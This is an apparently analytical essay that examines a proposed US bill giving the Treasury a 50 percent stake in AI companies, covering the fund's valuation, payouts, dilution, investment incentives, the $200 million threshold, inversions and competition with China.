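Some libertarians are quite fond of Alaska's dividend. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, a working paper from the Cato Institute, ranks it among the most successful experiments in managing natural resources. The money comes from royalties, which companies pay to the state as owner of the oil they extract. As the Washington Examiner stresses, the state already controlled the resource, and neither Alaska nor Norway seized half the equity of any company. (Norway does own 67 percent of the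 energy company Equinor, a figure that the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026) cites. But the Norwegian state founded the original company and later sold shares in it.)

The oil comparison therefore supports a royalty on data much better than it supports a 50 percent stake. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* outlines a similarplan, in which large technology companies that train on public data would pay fees whenever their models generate output and receive a license to use the data in return. Hobbyists and small American businesses would be exempt, and the fees would go into a fund for Americans. UnHerd's complaint about foreigners would apply to this plan too, but the government would not own a stake in the companies.

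Gallatin rejects the comparison for a different reason, arguing that the public benefits from oil because companies invest in it, not because the public owns it. In Alaska, companies do pay for the drilling, but residents also get a check because the state owns the oil.

The R Street Institute objects that AI systems are "not just there for the taking", because somebody has to create them. This is a good response to the bill's finding that AI is itself a public resource, but a weak one to Sanders' op-ed. The op-ed treats human knowledge as the resource, and that knowledge was already available when the companies took it.

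### How much of the value comes from data

Jeffrey Depp, a senior fellow at the conservative Committee for Justice, makes the most developed argument against attributing AI's value to its training data. In *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, published by Truth on the Market, he says Sanders treats raw data as the source of economic value and overlooks the discovery and technical judgment that make data useful. Depp draws on Israel Kirzner, an Austrian-school economist. That school emphasizes how entrepreneurs find opportunities others have missed. On this view, anyone could see that the internet was full of text, but the value came from people who took the risk of trying to turn it into something customers would buy.

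Depp's argument usefully corrects Bearer-Friend and Polcz, but both sides mistakenly treat an indispensable contribution as a claim to the whole value. A model is worthless without data, but also without engineers or computer chips, so by that reasoning each of the three contributors could claim 100 percent. Depp shows that the public didn't create all the value, but not that its contribution was worth nothing. The possibility of a licensing market for training data, which came up in the ROSS appeal, suggests that data can command a price.

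The Shapley value, a standard game theory formula for dividing joint gains, gives equal shares to contributors who are all indispensable. If the contributions are data, engineers and chips, each would get a third. Counting investors' money as a fourth contribution would cut the public's share to a quarter, while treating everything except the data as one contribution would raise it to half, the share Sanders proposes. So the premise can't settle the rate, and the two professors were wise to call it a mostly political question.

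People's Policy Project makes a more economic version of the argument, in which human writing is an input that AI companies got for free, so they should pay something for it to avoid windfall gains. This version has the advantage of not depending on a claim of theft. But an input that is free to every competitor doesn't necessarily make any of them rich. If all AI companies can train on the same public web pages, competition should push down prices until customers receive most of the benefit. R Street describes the leading labs as locked in a price war and still unprofitable, which is consistent with that prediction so far. Investors evidently expect large profits later, but those would have to come from something rivals couldn't easily copy, which text that anyone can download probably isn't.

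The premise also fits some covered companies much better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing. But the bill also covers companies that make computing hardware for AI, which isn't made from public data, and R Street expects it to reach Nvidia and Dell. Nvidia would certainly have sold fewer chips without public data to train on, but power companies would also have sold less electricity, and Sanders isn't seeking a 50 percent stake in them.

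## What the fund would be worth and what it could pay

Sanders' office says the fund would start out worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Critics reply that the bill would destroy much of this value before anyone got a check, and they are probably right that it would destroy some. But the fund would also own an enormous amount of stock and very little cash, which is a more basic problem with the promised payments that most critics overlook.

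### The $7 trillion estimate

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, enough for a payment of about $1,020 a year, or $85 a month, to each of some 342 million people. The Center Square, a news service, calculates $1,045, evidently using a slightly smaller population. Both figures assume that Congress would spend the whole amount on checks. But the same 5 percent is also meant to pay for health care, education and housing, and any money spent on those would reduce the checks. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders avoids this conflict by postponing the services until the companies have grown.

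The $7 trillion figure is harder to check because neither the press release nor the bill's summary lists the companies behind it. If a half stake is worth that much, the covered businesses must be worth $14 trillion in total. Recent valuations give a rough idea of which companies that total has to include. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives the market values of several large companies on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI is still private, but *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the price investors put on it earlier that month.

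| Company | Value of the whole company | Fund's half | Yearly payment per person at 5 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $278 |
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $263 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $1.95 trillion | $0.98 trillion | $143 |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $128 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $0.63 trillion | $91 |
| Total | $12.35 trillion | $6.18 trillion | $903 |

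Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would together pay about $360 a person, roughly a third of what Sanders promises. Even that figure is too high, because it includes SpaceX's rocket business, which the bill would split off from its AI business. Adding all of Microsoft and Nvidia still leaves the total more than $1.5 trillion short of the $14 trillion estimate, and much of Microsoft has nothing to do with AI. Reaching that estimate therefore requires including the chip makers and large parts of companies such as Google and Amazon. Including chip makers is a problem for Sanders because his argument about training data is weakest for them.

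The companies' values also change a great deal without any action by Congress. In June 2026, Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security technologist Bruce Schneier valued Nvidia at about $5 trillion in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. An Associated Press report in Newsday put Anthropic at $965 billion the same month. By late November, Nvidia had lost about $1.4 trillion and Anthropic had gained nearly $800 billion. Those two changes alone would have cut the yearly payment by about $45 a person.

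Stakes in private companies would also be hard to value. Under the bill, the Treasury could value their shares at the most recent transaction price. For OpenAI, that price comes from an $11 billion funding round, less than 1 percent of the company's supposed value, and the Treasury would use it to value a $625 billion stake. Anthropic's example suggests that such valuations can be unreliable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), the company was aiming for at most $1.02 trillion on 10 November. Nine days later, it was worth $2.01 trillion around noon and $1.75 trillion by the close of trading.

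Adding up company values also counts some money twice, because AI companies own parts of each other. The British magazine Prospect describes how Nvidia invests in AI companies that then buy its chips. The magazine's main example is a $100 billion deal with OpenAI. Suppose company A is worth $100, including $20 for its half of company B, which is worth $40. Adding half of each company's value gives $70. But issuing new B shares to the Treasury would reduce A's stake in B to $10 and A's value to $90, so the fund's halves would be worth $65.

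The bill bases each year's payment on the average of the fund's month-end values over that same fiscal year. This smooths out some of the swings, but it also means nobody could know the exact amount until the year was over.

### Whether the bill would lower its own estimate

Reason objected on 19 June that Sanders' $7 trillion figure relies on current valuations, while the bill would probably lower the companies' value. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that legislators who want a new tax almost always overestimate what it will raise, and that this one would lower the valuations Sanders is probably using.

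This objection is different from dilution, which halves the price of each share but leaves the company's total value unchanged. Sanders' estimate already accounts for dilution. Arguing that the fund would be worth only $3.5 trillion because share prices would halve counts the dilution twice.

The objection by Reason and Magness is about a fall in the value of the whole company, which would come on top of the dilution:

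| Fall in the companies' total value | Fund's half | Yearly payment per person | New price of a $10 share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $7.0 trillion | $1,020 | $5.00 |
| 10 percent | $6.3 trillion | $920 | $4.50 |
| 30 percent | $4.9 trillion | $715 | $3.50 |
| 50 percent | $3.5 trillion | $510 | $2.50 |

The payment shrinks in proportion to the companies' value, so Americans would still get about $715 each after a 30 percent fall. But shareholders would lose 65 percent of their money, or $9.1 trillion, while the fund gained only $4.9 trillion. The other $4.2 trillion would disappear. If the companies' value falls by a fraction *d*, existing owners lose (1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*) dollars for every dollar the fund receives, which is $1.86 when *d* is 30 percent.

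Neither Reason nor Magness gives a figure for how far the value would fall, and 30 percent is only an illustration. The transfer wouldn't change how well a company's chips or models work, or what customers would pay for them. But the bill would make it more expensive to raise new capital, and it would give board seats to people who may put public goals ahead of profit. Investors would surely pay less for such a company, so I would treat $7 trillion as an upper limit on the fund's value at today's prices.

 

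The government would share in any losses because it would own half of each company. If the companies' value fell by 30 percent after the transfer, the fund would lose $2.1 trillion. Sanders' answer is that the public can't lose. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters, as quoted by Munis (2026) in *Make AI work for ordinary people*. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the public would still be poorer after such a fall than before it. The press release is therefore wrong to say that the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not.

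Valuations could also collapse for reasons unrelated to the bill. Dean Baker, a left-wing economist who admires Sanders, thinks AI is probably in a massive bubble. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he points out that Nvidia's value peaked at about 20 percent of American GDP, while Microsoft's peaked at less than 6 percent in the technology bubble of the late 1990s. If he is right, the checks would be much smaller than Sanders promises, though the fund would get the shares for free and they would still be worth something.

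### What retirement savers would lose

Tim Swarens, a former opinion editor at USA Today, thinks the bill would mainly hurt ordinary people with 401(k)s, the retirement accounts many Americans have through their employers. In his Star-Telegram column, *Bernie Sanders' latest horrible idea may wreck your 401(k)*, he says it would strip $7 trillion from the private sector. Reason had already cited 401(k)s on 2 June as evidence that AI benefits most Americans, because the average balance at Fidelity Investments rose 11 percent in a year. That figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI, but savers have more to lose if much of it did.

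A saver's overall gain or loss would depend on how much covered stock she owns. Dividing the $7 trillion fund equally would give each American a notional share of about $20,500. A saver would lose half the value of her covered stock, so she would break even with about $41,000 of it. Someone with $200,000 in a 401(k), a quarter of it in covered businesses, would lose $25,000 and come out $4,500 behind, while someone with $20,000 in covered stock would lose $10,000 and come out ahead. If the bill also reduced the companies' value by 30 percent, the break-even point would drop to about $22,000.

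Wealthy households own most American stock, so most people would probably gain on paper. Swarens is therefore wrong that ordinary savers would suffer the most, though many would suffer.

But a notional share in the fund is a poor substitute for a retirement account. Its owner could not sell it or leave it to her children, and she would receive money only when Congress voted to pay it out. The loss would also come before the payments, and a 60-year-old who lost $25,000 would need more than 24 years of checks to get it back.

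### The data-center moratorium

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. The R Street Institute finds it strange that Sanders expects $7 trillion from an industry whose growth he is trying to block.

In *From Smash to Grab*, published in National Review on 2 June, Stuttaford (2026) noticed the same tension but explained it differently. He thinks the fund is meant as another way to slow AI down rather than to enrich taxpayers. This reading is uncharitable, but it isn't far from Sanders's own statement in the press release that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can consistently prefer a smaller fund and slower progress, but not while advertising checks based on valuations that assume rapid growth.

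A defender could also argue that the two bills fit together. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, the moratorium would last until Congress had enacted several laws, including government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, protection against higher electricity prices, and a community veto over data centers. Stuttaford quotes another of Sanders' aims, that AI's economic gains should benefit workers as well as the owners of technology companies, and the fund would presumably help achieve it. But the fund would do nothing about electricity prices or community vetoes, and R Street considers the moratorium's safety standard impossible to satisfy.

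The moratorium would hurt some covered companies more than others. Owners of existing data centers might benefit, because data centers would become scarcer. Nvidia would lose sales at home and probably abroad, since the moratorium bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without adequate safeguards. Nvidia's shares would make up about a quarter of a $7 trillion fund, so the moratorium would probably shrink the checks overall. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders took up in September makes R Street's charge harder to answer, because investors are paying partly for the chance that these companies will build it.

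### Misreadings of the tax

The critics who misdescribed the tax were wrong by large amounts of money. PJ Media described it as a tax on profits, which made Sanders' plan sound milder than it is. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so a tax on profits would have raised nothing from that quarter's operations.

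R Street's mistake about gross receipts is in the opposite direction. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so a 50 percent tax on gross receipts would have cost it $8.5 billion in cash, fifteen times its operating loss.

The $1,000 a month in Reason's headline would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and use up the fund in less than two years.

### Where the cash would come from

Sanders told reporters that the yearly payments would come from dividends, the cash that companies pay their shareholders. Roll Call reports that he also acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. When a reporter asked what would happen if they stayed that way, he said, "We will see what happens."

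A company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. For the fund to collect $350 billion a year in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5 percent of their total value. Large technology companies typically pay less than 1 percent. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, enough for checks of about $205.

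The AI labs could contribute very little of this at the moment. R Street cites leaked reports that OpenAI had operating losses of 237 percent in 2024 and 160 percent in 2025, presumably as a share of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is 109 percent of revenue, an improvement if the measures are comparable, but hardly a source of dividends. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, and its operating loss in the third was about 3 percent of revenue. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.)

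An optimist about AI could answer that the dividends will come eventually, since investors wouldn't value these businesses at $14 trillion unless they expected huge payouts. But the $7 trillion stake reflects profits that investors hope for over decades, and Sanders wants to start sending checks right away.

The commission could use its votes to press for earlier dividends, but R Street's complaint would then be more accurate. Large dividends, unlike the tax itself, would take cash that the labs now spend on computing and research.

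The fund could also sell shares. Axios and Roll Call reported that the bill forbids this, but the U.S. Senate text says only that no payment from the fund "shall require the sale" of its stock, which seems to leave the commission free to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz likewise assume the fund could sell shares regularly, and say its stake is so large that this wouldn't weaken its influence over the companies.

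That seems too hopeful. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake in each company would drop from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after the first year, too little to block an ordinary majority vote by itself. After ten years it would be about 30 percent. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the biggest initial public offering ever, and the fund would have to sell more than four times as much stock every year. Selling on that scale would tend to push prices down.

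Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the stock could support government borrowing. The bill doesn't give the fund power to borrow, so this would probably mean ordinary federal debt. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $350 billion for one year's checks would add $14 billion a year to the government's interest costs until it repaid the money.

### Wealth funds in Alaska, Norway and elsewhere

Sanders points out that more than 100 sovereign wealth funds already exist, but his would be unusually large. According to the U.S. Senate summary of the bill, the world's major funds hold a combined total of over $15 trillion, so the AI fund would be nearly half as large as all of them together.

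Reason's article of 2 June warns about how governments use such funds. Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's to pay for the war in Ukraine. Iran uses its fund to finance Hezbollah and Hamas, and Human Rights Watch has linked Saudi Arabia's to human rights abuses. Reason concedes that an American fund probably wouldn't be used for anything so bad, but thinks hundreds of billions of dollars could still tempt officials. Moran, in PJ Media, asks whether anyone seriously believes the government would use the money to benefit society.

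These comparisons have little bearing on Sanders' bill. Putin didn't need a wealth fund to become an autocrat, and Iran's government would presumably finance Hezbollah with other money if it had no fund. Under the bill, Congress would have to approve every payment to the public, and the money could go only toward direct payments and Americans' standard of living. The second category is broad, though, since it includes "a healthy and habitable environment". Congress could also use the fund to pay for existing programs and spend the savings on anything.

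Norway's fund is a better comparison. Reason says that Norwegian lawmakers may spend no more than 3 percent of it a year. The same limit would reduce Sanders' payment to about $615. Norway also spreads its money over thousands of companies worldwide, so its fund can survive a bad decade in any one industry. Sanders' fund would start with stock in a single industry, and the bill doesn't require the commission to diversify.

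Schena (2026), who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that anyone designing an AI fund would have to decide how the government would get the stock, which companies it would choose, and where the money to invest would come from. The bill settles all three, because the government would get the stock by taxing the companies, a $200 million threshold would determine which companies, and the government wouldn't need any money. Axios objects that wealth funds are for countries with surpluses, not indebted ones like the United States, but a country doesn't need a surplus to accept free shares.

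Schena also asks how the government would earn income from its stakes, and what would happen if the companies proved unprofitable and their stock fell. The bill doesn't really explain how the stakes would produce income. If the stock fell, the yearly payment would fall too, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue the companies.

Alaska's fund, which Sanders cites as a model for direct payments, shows that even a rich fund can pay small checks. Schena puts it at $91 billion, or roughly $123,000 for each of about 740,000 residents, six times as much per person as Sanders' fund would have. Yet Alaska's payment for 2026 is $1,200, only slightly more than Sanders promises, because the state also uses the fund to help pay for its budget, which Reason calls siphoning. If Congress divided the AI fund's money the way Alaska does, each American would get about $200 a year.

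People also could not count on the same amount every year. The bill's findings list Alaska's recent payments, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, rose to $1,702 in 2024, and fell to $1,000 in 2025.

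## How the bill would affect investment

The fund would also depend on people continuing to invest in AI companies after the government had taken half of them, and critics expect them to invest much less. Defenders' best reply, that the tax happens only once, is not true.

In theory, a tax that takes half of a company's stock raises money without discouraging investment if it comes as a surprise and everyone is certain it will never be repeated. A company that has already spent $1 billion on a data center can't undo the spending, and the data center is still worth running. The next one is still worth building too, because the private owners would bear only half its cost in return for half its profits.

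The bill could discourage new investment if investors think Congress might take another stake later. Suppose an investor can put $100 into a project that will be worth $130. If she sees a one-in-four chance that Congress will later take half of the project, she can expect about $114 on average and will probably go ahead. At even odds she can expect only $97.50, so she will keep her money.

Depp, writing in Truth on the Market, calls this "confiscation risk". Chris Talgo of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts in Townhall's *Bernie’s Stupid Scheme to Socialize AI Must Be Stopped* that the same reasoning would justify taking half of oil companies, retailers and grocery chains. He more or less admits that this is a slippery-slope argument, but investors' fears can reduce investment whether or not they are reasonable. A Supreme Court ruling in favor of the tax would also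 make those fears more reasonable, because other industries would have less reason to think the Constitution protected them.

One Congress cannot bind the next. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, notes that the Social Security Act of 1935 envisioned a large reserve fund and that Congress had mostly abandoned the idea within four years. Hoover worries that later governments would spend an AI fund on other things, but they could break a promise never to repeat a tax at least as easily.

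Bearer-Friend and Polcz also wanted a one-time tax, for a different reason. In their law journal article, they say they don't envision the government getting a controlling stake, and point out that even a low rate could eventually produce one if the tax were collected every year. Under their proposal, each company would pay once, including companies that only later grow into the definition of an AI firm. Sanders' bill works the same way but adds a tax on new shares.

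### A free share for every new share

The additional tax matches every new share with a free one for the Treasury. Axios describes this as ceding 50 percent of the additional equity, which is correct only if the government's shares count as part of that equity. (The drafters did remember to exempt the free shares themselves, which would otherwise have triggered more free shares forever.)

The cost to investors is easiest to see in an example. The figures here are invented, but the calculation follows the U.S. Senate text.

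A hypothetical company is worth $10 billion and has a billion shares, at $10 each. The fund and private investors each own half the shares, worth $5 billion. The company now sells $1 billion in new stock to build a data center. If the data center is worth what it costs, the whole company will be worth $11 billion.

The buyers won't pay $1 billion unless they get stock worth $1 billion. The fund receives the same number of shares, so it also gets stock worth $1 billion. That leaves $9 billion for the original billion shares, so their price drops to $9. The earlier private owners now have $4.5 billion. The fund has $4.5 billion in old shares and $1 billion in new ones, or $5.5 billion. Raising the money has moved half a billion dollars from the earlier private owners to the fund.

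For those owners to break even, the data center has to be worth $2 billion, twice what it cost:

| Value of the $1 billion project | Earlier private owners' stock under the bill | The same stock without the additional tax | Fund's stock under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $4.5 billion | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $4.75 billion | $5.25 billion | $5.75 billion |
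| $2 billion | $5 billion | $5.5 billion | $6 billion |
| $3 billion | $5.5 billion | $6 billion | $6.5 billion |

If a covered company sells stock to fund a project, the project has to be worth more than twice the amount raised before the earlier private owners gain anything. This is true whatever the size of the company or of the fund's existing stake. A project that turns $1 billion into $1.5 billion is an excellent investment, but those owners would lose $250 million on it and would want the company to turn it down.

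The bill would distort the fund's incentives in the opposite direction. If the $1 billion data center were worth only $500 million, the private owners would lose $750 million and the fund would still gain $250 million. The commission, which would vote half the shares, would therefore have a financial reason to support stock sales for projects that waste money.

The additional tax protects the fund's share of the votes, at a high cost to the company's other shareholders. It isn't needed to protect the public's money. Without the tax, the fund's stake in the example would fall from 50 percent to about 45 after a fairly priced sale, but its stock would still be worth $5 billion.

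The amounts would be largest for the companies that raise the most money. If the bill had been in force when Anthropic went public, and the fund had already owned half the company, the fund would have received $81 billion in free stock to match what investors bought, and the earlier private owners would have lost about $40 billion.

Paying employees in stock would cost the private owners twice as much as paying them in cash. Suppose the company in the example pays an engineer $200,000. If it pays her in cash, the private owners and the fund each bear $100,000 of the cost. If it pays her in stock, it must also give the fund $200,000 in free shares. The free shares cancel the fund's part of the cost, so the private owners bear the whole $200,000.

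The bill taxes stock that a company transfers or delivers to its staff, but apparently not cash bonuses. Companies would presumably respond by paying more in cash or offering cash bonuses that rise with the share price. But many young companies pay in stock because they don't have the cash.

Buybacks would make the problem worse by raising the fund's stake above half. Technology companies often buy back shares to offset the ones they give employees. Suppose the fund owned half of a company's 200 shares, and each year the company gave its staff 4 shares, gave the fund 4 to match, and bought 4 back from private investors. After ten years the fund would own 140 of 240 shares, or 58 percent, and the government would have the controlling stake that Bearer-Friend and Polcz hoped to avoid.

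### Profits and borrowed money

A company that pays for a project out of profits or with a loan issues no stock and owes no additional tax. If the company in the example borrowed $1 billion for a data center worth $1.5 billion, the private owners and the fund would each gain $250 million. The private owners would bear half the cost and receive half the value, so they would want the company to go ahead with any project worth more than it costs.

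This exception is much more useful to Nvidia, which has large profits, than to OpenAI, which is still losing money. It would help Google and Microsoft less than one might expect because, as the R Street Institute points out, splitting off their AI businesses would end the internal subsidies that pay for AI systems and facilities. Those businesses might then have to sell stock too, and pay the additional tax.

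R Street is therefore right to worry about the unprofitable labs, although the bill would hurt their fundraising rather than their revenue. For each dollar of stock they sold to new shareholders, they would have to give the government a dollar's worth too.

Labs that replaced stock with debt would be more likely to go bankrupt, because a company that loses money can skip a dividend but not an interest payment. The bill forbids the fund to rescue them. Labs might try loans whose interest rises with profits, since the bill defines a corporation's equity as its stock, but the Treasury could argue that such loans are really stock. Convertible notes, which start as loans and later turn into shares, would probably only delay the tax until the company issued the shares.

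The additional tax would also apply to takeovers. A covered company that bought a $1 billion startup with new shares would have to issue $2 billion in stock, half of it to the fund. Startup investors often make their money when a larger company buys the startup, so they would have one less way to get paid or have to accept a lower price.

### What supporters say about investment

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who support the bill, expect it to reduce investment because dilution would make AI companies less appealing to investors. They also accept that public representatives might pause or delay some kinds of development. They consider both drawbacks small compared with the current and growing harms of AI.

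Some critics of the bill think the damage would be limited, because AI has driven up stock prices so much that the industry can probably withstand another tax. This is plausible for the best projects. An investor who expects to make ten times her money will still invest if the government takes half. But the projects at risk are only fairly good, and high average returns are weak evidence of how many such projects there are.

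Bearer-Friend and Polcz also cite an argument that the tax system already subsidizes AI heavily, so taxing it more would treat it more like other industries. That could justify ending the subsidies or imposing a tax of about the same size, but only a very large subsidy would justify a 50 percent stake.

Another reply is that the tax would give the government its shares at no cost to taxpayers. Avi-Yonah relates that the two professors contrast their plan on this point with the Trump administration's investment in Intel. But the plan is expensive for investors because the shares are free. If the fund in the example paid market price for its matching shares, the company would receive $2 billion instead of $1 billion, and the earlier owners would lose nothing. The professors acknowledge that public pension funds, which supporters often cite as precedents, normally buy their shares.

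In their blog post, Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a law would be better for business than private deals with the government, which expose companies to sudden and opaque decisions. They mention an incident in which the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. A statute, they argue, would be more predictable. A company could plan for a known tax more easily than for a president's changing wishes. But it could not predict how the commission would vote its half of the shares, and nothing in the bill stops a president from making other demands.

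Neither R Street nor the Hoover Institution estimates how much investment would fall. Hoover says only that the effects might be modest in some industries and considerably larger in AI, because so many other businesses build on what AI companies produce. Share prices from June 2026 wouldn't provide a reliable estimate either, because the bill was unlikely to pass. If investors gave it a 1 percent chance and expected to lose 65 percent of their investment if it passed, prices should have dropped by 0.65 percent, and technology stocks often move more than that on an ordinary day.

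### Staying below $200 million

A company with $199 million a year in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. If investors valued the second company at 20 times its receipts, it would be worth about $4 billion, so the additional $2 million in receipts would cost its owners about $2 billion in stock.

The owners could recover their loss only by doubling the size of the company. If both are valued at the same multiple of receipts, half of a company with $398 million in receipts is worth as much as all of a company with $199 million. At any size between $200 million and $398 million, the owners would have been better off if the company had stopped growing at $199 million.

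Depp argues in Truth on the Market that the bill would encourage firms to organize around a political threshold instead of consumer demand. He is surely right about companies near the $200 million threshold, which could turn away customers or delay a new product to stay below it. They could also sell themselves for cash to a company that already owed the tax. If the buyer absorbed the startup without issuing new shares, the startup's owners would get the full price and the fund would get no new stock. This part of the bill would therefore make it easier for a few giant AI companies, whose power Sanders wants to reduce, to buy up their future competitors.

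The threshold would affect investment in companies still far below it. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup that has a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $3 billion and will otherwise be worthless. On average, they can expect to get back $150 million. Under the bill, the government would take half of the $3 billion if the startup succeeded but bear none of the loss if it failed. The investors could then expect only $75 million, less than they put in, so they would have good reason not to invest.

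Most startups never come close to $200 million in receipts, so they would never owe the tax. But venture capital depends on a few huge successes to make up for many losses, and those companies would cross the threshold.

The drafters anticipated some of the ways companies might try to avoid the bill. The Senate text counts companies under common control as one, so a founder couldn't split a $300 million business into two $150 million ones to keep full ownership of both. It also requires businesses that buy large amounts of AI products or services to report what they bought and from whom, an idea that appears in the professors' article. These reports would make it hard to hide sales to big customers, but they wouldn't cover a company's sales to millions of small ones.

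The common-control rule could apply to companies that weren't trying to avoid the bill. If one parent company owned five AI startups with $50 million each in receipts, their combined receipts would be $250 million, and each startup could owe half its stock.

A single year with receipts above $200 million is enough to trigger the tax, and the bill doesn't return any shares if receipts later fall. The bill also doesn't adjust the $200 million threshold for inflation, so it would reach smaller and smaller companies in real terms. It does, however, require the Treasury to make yearly updates to the amount of computing power that makes an AI model large enough to count.

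Graduated rates would avoid the sudden loss at $200 million. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention them as a possibility, but Sanders chose a single 50 percent rate.

### Leaving the country

American companies have sometimes escaped taxes by merging with a foreign company and making it their new parent, which tax lawyers call an inversion. Existing law generally treats the new parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it. For covered AI companies, the Senate text would lower that threshold to more than 50 percent.

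Even if the old shareholders kept less than that, the new parent would count as American if executives ran the group mainly from the United States and the group had significant business there, meaning at least a quarter of its employees, payroll, assets or income. Leddy lists these tests among the bill's methods for capturing domestic AI activity.

A company couldn't reduce its tax under the bill by building abroad. The tax applies to the company's stock, which represents everything the company owns in any country. A company that built its next data center in Norway instead of Texas would owe the same number of shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz count this global reach as an advantage over income taxes. The Hoover Institution warns that targeting one industry can push activity elsewhere, but where a company's owners are matters more under this bill than where it builds.

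A company could still avoid the new rules by merging with a foreign group that does substantial business in its home country, because the bill makes an exception for such groups. It could also sell itself to a larger foreign company that runs the business from abroad, as long as its shareholders ended up owning no more than half of the buyer. The rules would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the text is unclear on whether they would apply to a company that had left before then.

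Founders could also start their companies abroad. The bill defines a covered company as "any corporation or partnership" that meets its tests, without requiring it to be American or to earn its receipts in the United States. Read literally, it would make a successful AI company in London or Seoul give half its stock to the U.S. Treasury. Congress can override the charter of an American company, but it would have great difficulty making a British one issue shares against British law. This would give an American engineer who wanted to start an AI company without giving up half of it a good reason to move to London.

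Investors could avoid the tax without relocating. An American pension fund, for example, could buy shares in foreign AI companies or in American companies in other industries.

### Whether China would take the lead

R Street says the bill would "hand China the lead" in AI and advanced computing. Talgo also warns about China and Russia in Townhall, but there he is discussing Sanders' proposed moratorium on data centers, which he compares to freezing computer development during the Cold War. He predicts that under the fund, political interference would turn AI companies into "zombies". The American Action Forum likewise expects government involvement in boardrooms to slow innovation.

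At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. If the American lead were six months, and the bill slowed American companies' progress by a quarter while Chinese companies kept up their pace, the lead would disappear in two years.

R Street doesn't show that the bill would slow American companies by that much, and the companies would still have their existing models, chips and engineers. R Street would have a stronger case if it argued that the bill would raise the cost of new funding for the companies that keep the United States ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading companies, depend heavily on money from investors, so the additional tax would hit them especially hard. Google's AI business would lose the support of Google's advertising profits.

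Chinese companies may keep up partly by learning from American ones. If so, slower progress in the United States would slow China as well, and the American lead would shrink less than calculated.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply with the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that impressed the industry in early 2025 by matching American rivals with fewer chips and less electricity. They note that China's government plays a larger role in managing private firms. The example suggests that AI companies can make rapid progress with government involvement, but it doesn't show that investors will fund new models after the government takes half the stock. The professors also say that the full extent of DeepSeek's relationship with the Chinese government is unknown.

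Baker, who opposes the fund from the left, is much less worried about Chinese competition. He expects Chinese AI to be very competitive and probably much cheaper than American AI, and he doesn't want protectionism to keep Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "ridiculously rich". If he is right, American customers would benefit from Chinese models even if American shareholders suffered. But cheap Chinese competition would make it harder for American companies to recover the tax by raising prices.

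These effects would not bother people who, like Sanders, want AI to slow down everywhere, but the bill would do almost nothing to slow it in China. Its only real requirement for Chinese companies is that they give half their stock to the U.S. Treasury, which follows from its loose definition of a covered company.

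## Which companies are covered and how they would be split

The bill's loose definition of a covered company also affects which American companies would owe the tax. Sanders mostly criticizes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but Reason said on 19 June that he "doesn't spare any sector of the tech industry" and named Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as companies that would owe it. The R Street Institute added IBM. The American Action Forum said only that the tax would probably reach beyond the industry's leading firms.

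The critics are broadly right that the bill could cover companies only distantly connected to AI. The U.S. Senate text applies the $200 million threshold to businesses engaged in "activities related to" AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Reason wrote "tangentially related", which is stronger than the bill's wording, but the bill doesn't limit how distant the relation can be. An electric utility that sells $200 million of power to data centers is arguably engaged in a related activity, and so is a bank that lends to them. However, Sanders has never called for a 50 percent stake in electric utilities, and a court might well read the phrase more narrowly.

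### The four AI activities

A data center qualifies if somebody uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also qualifies, whether or not it runs AI, if it has more than 20 megawatts of power and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. These are reasonable signs of AI hardware, which uses a lot of electricity and gets very hot. But a large Bitcoin mine or weather-forecasting center could have the same equipment, and would then be an AI data center under the bill.

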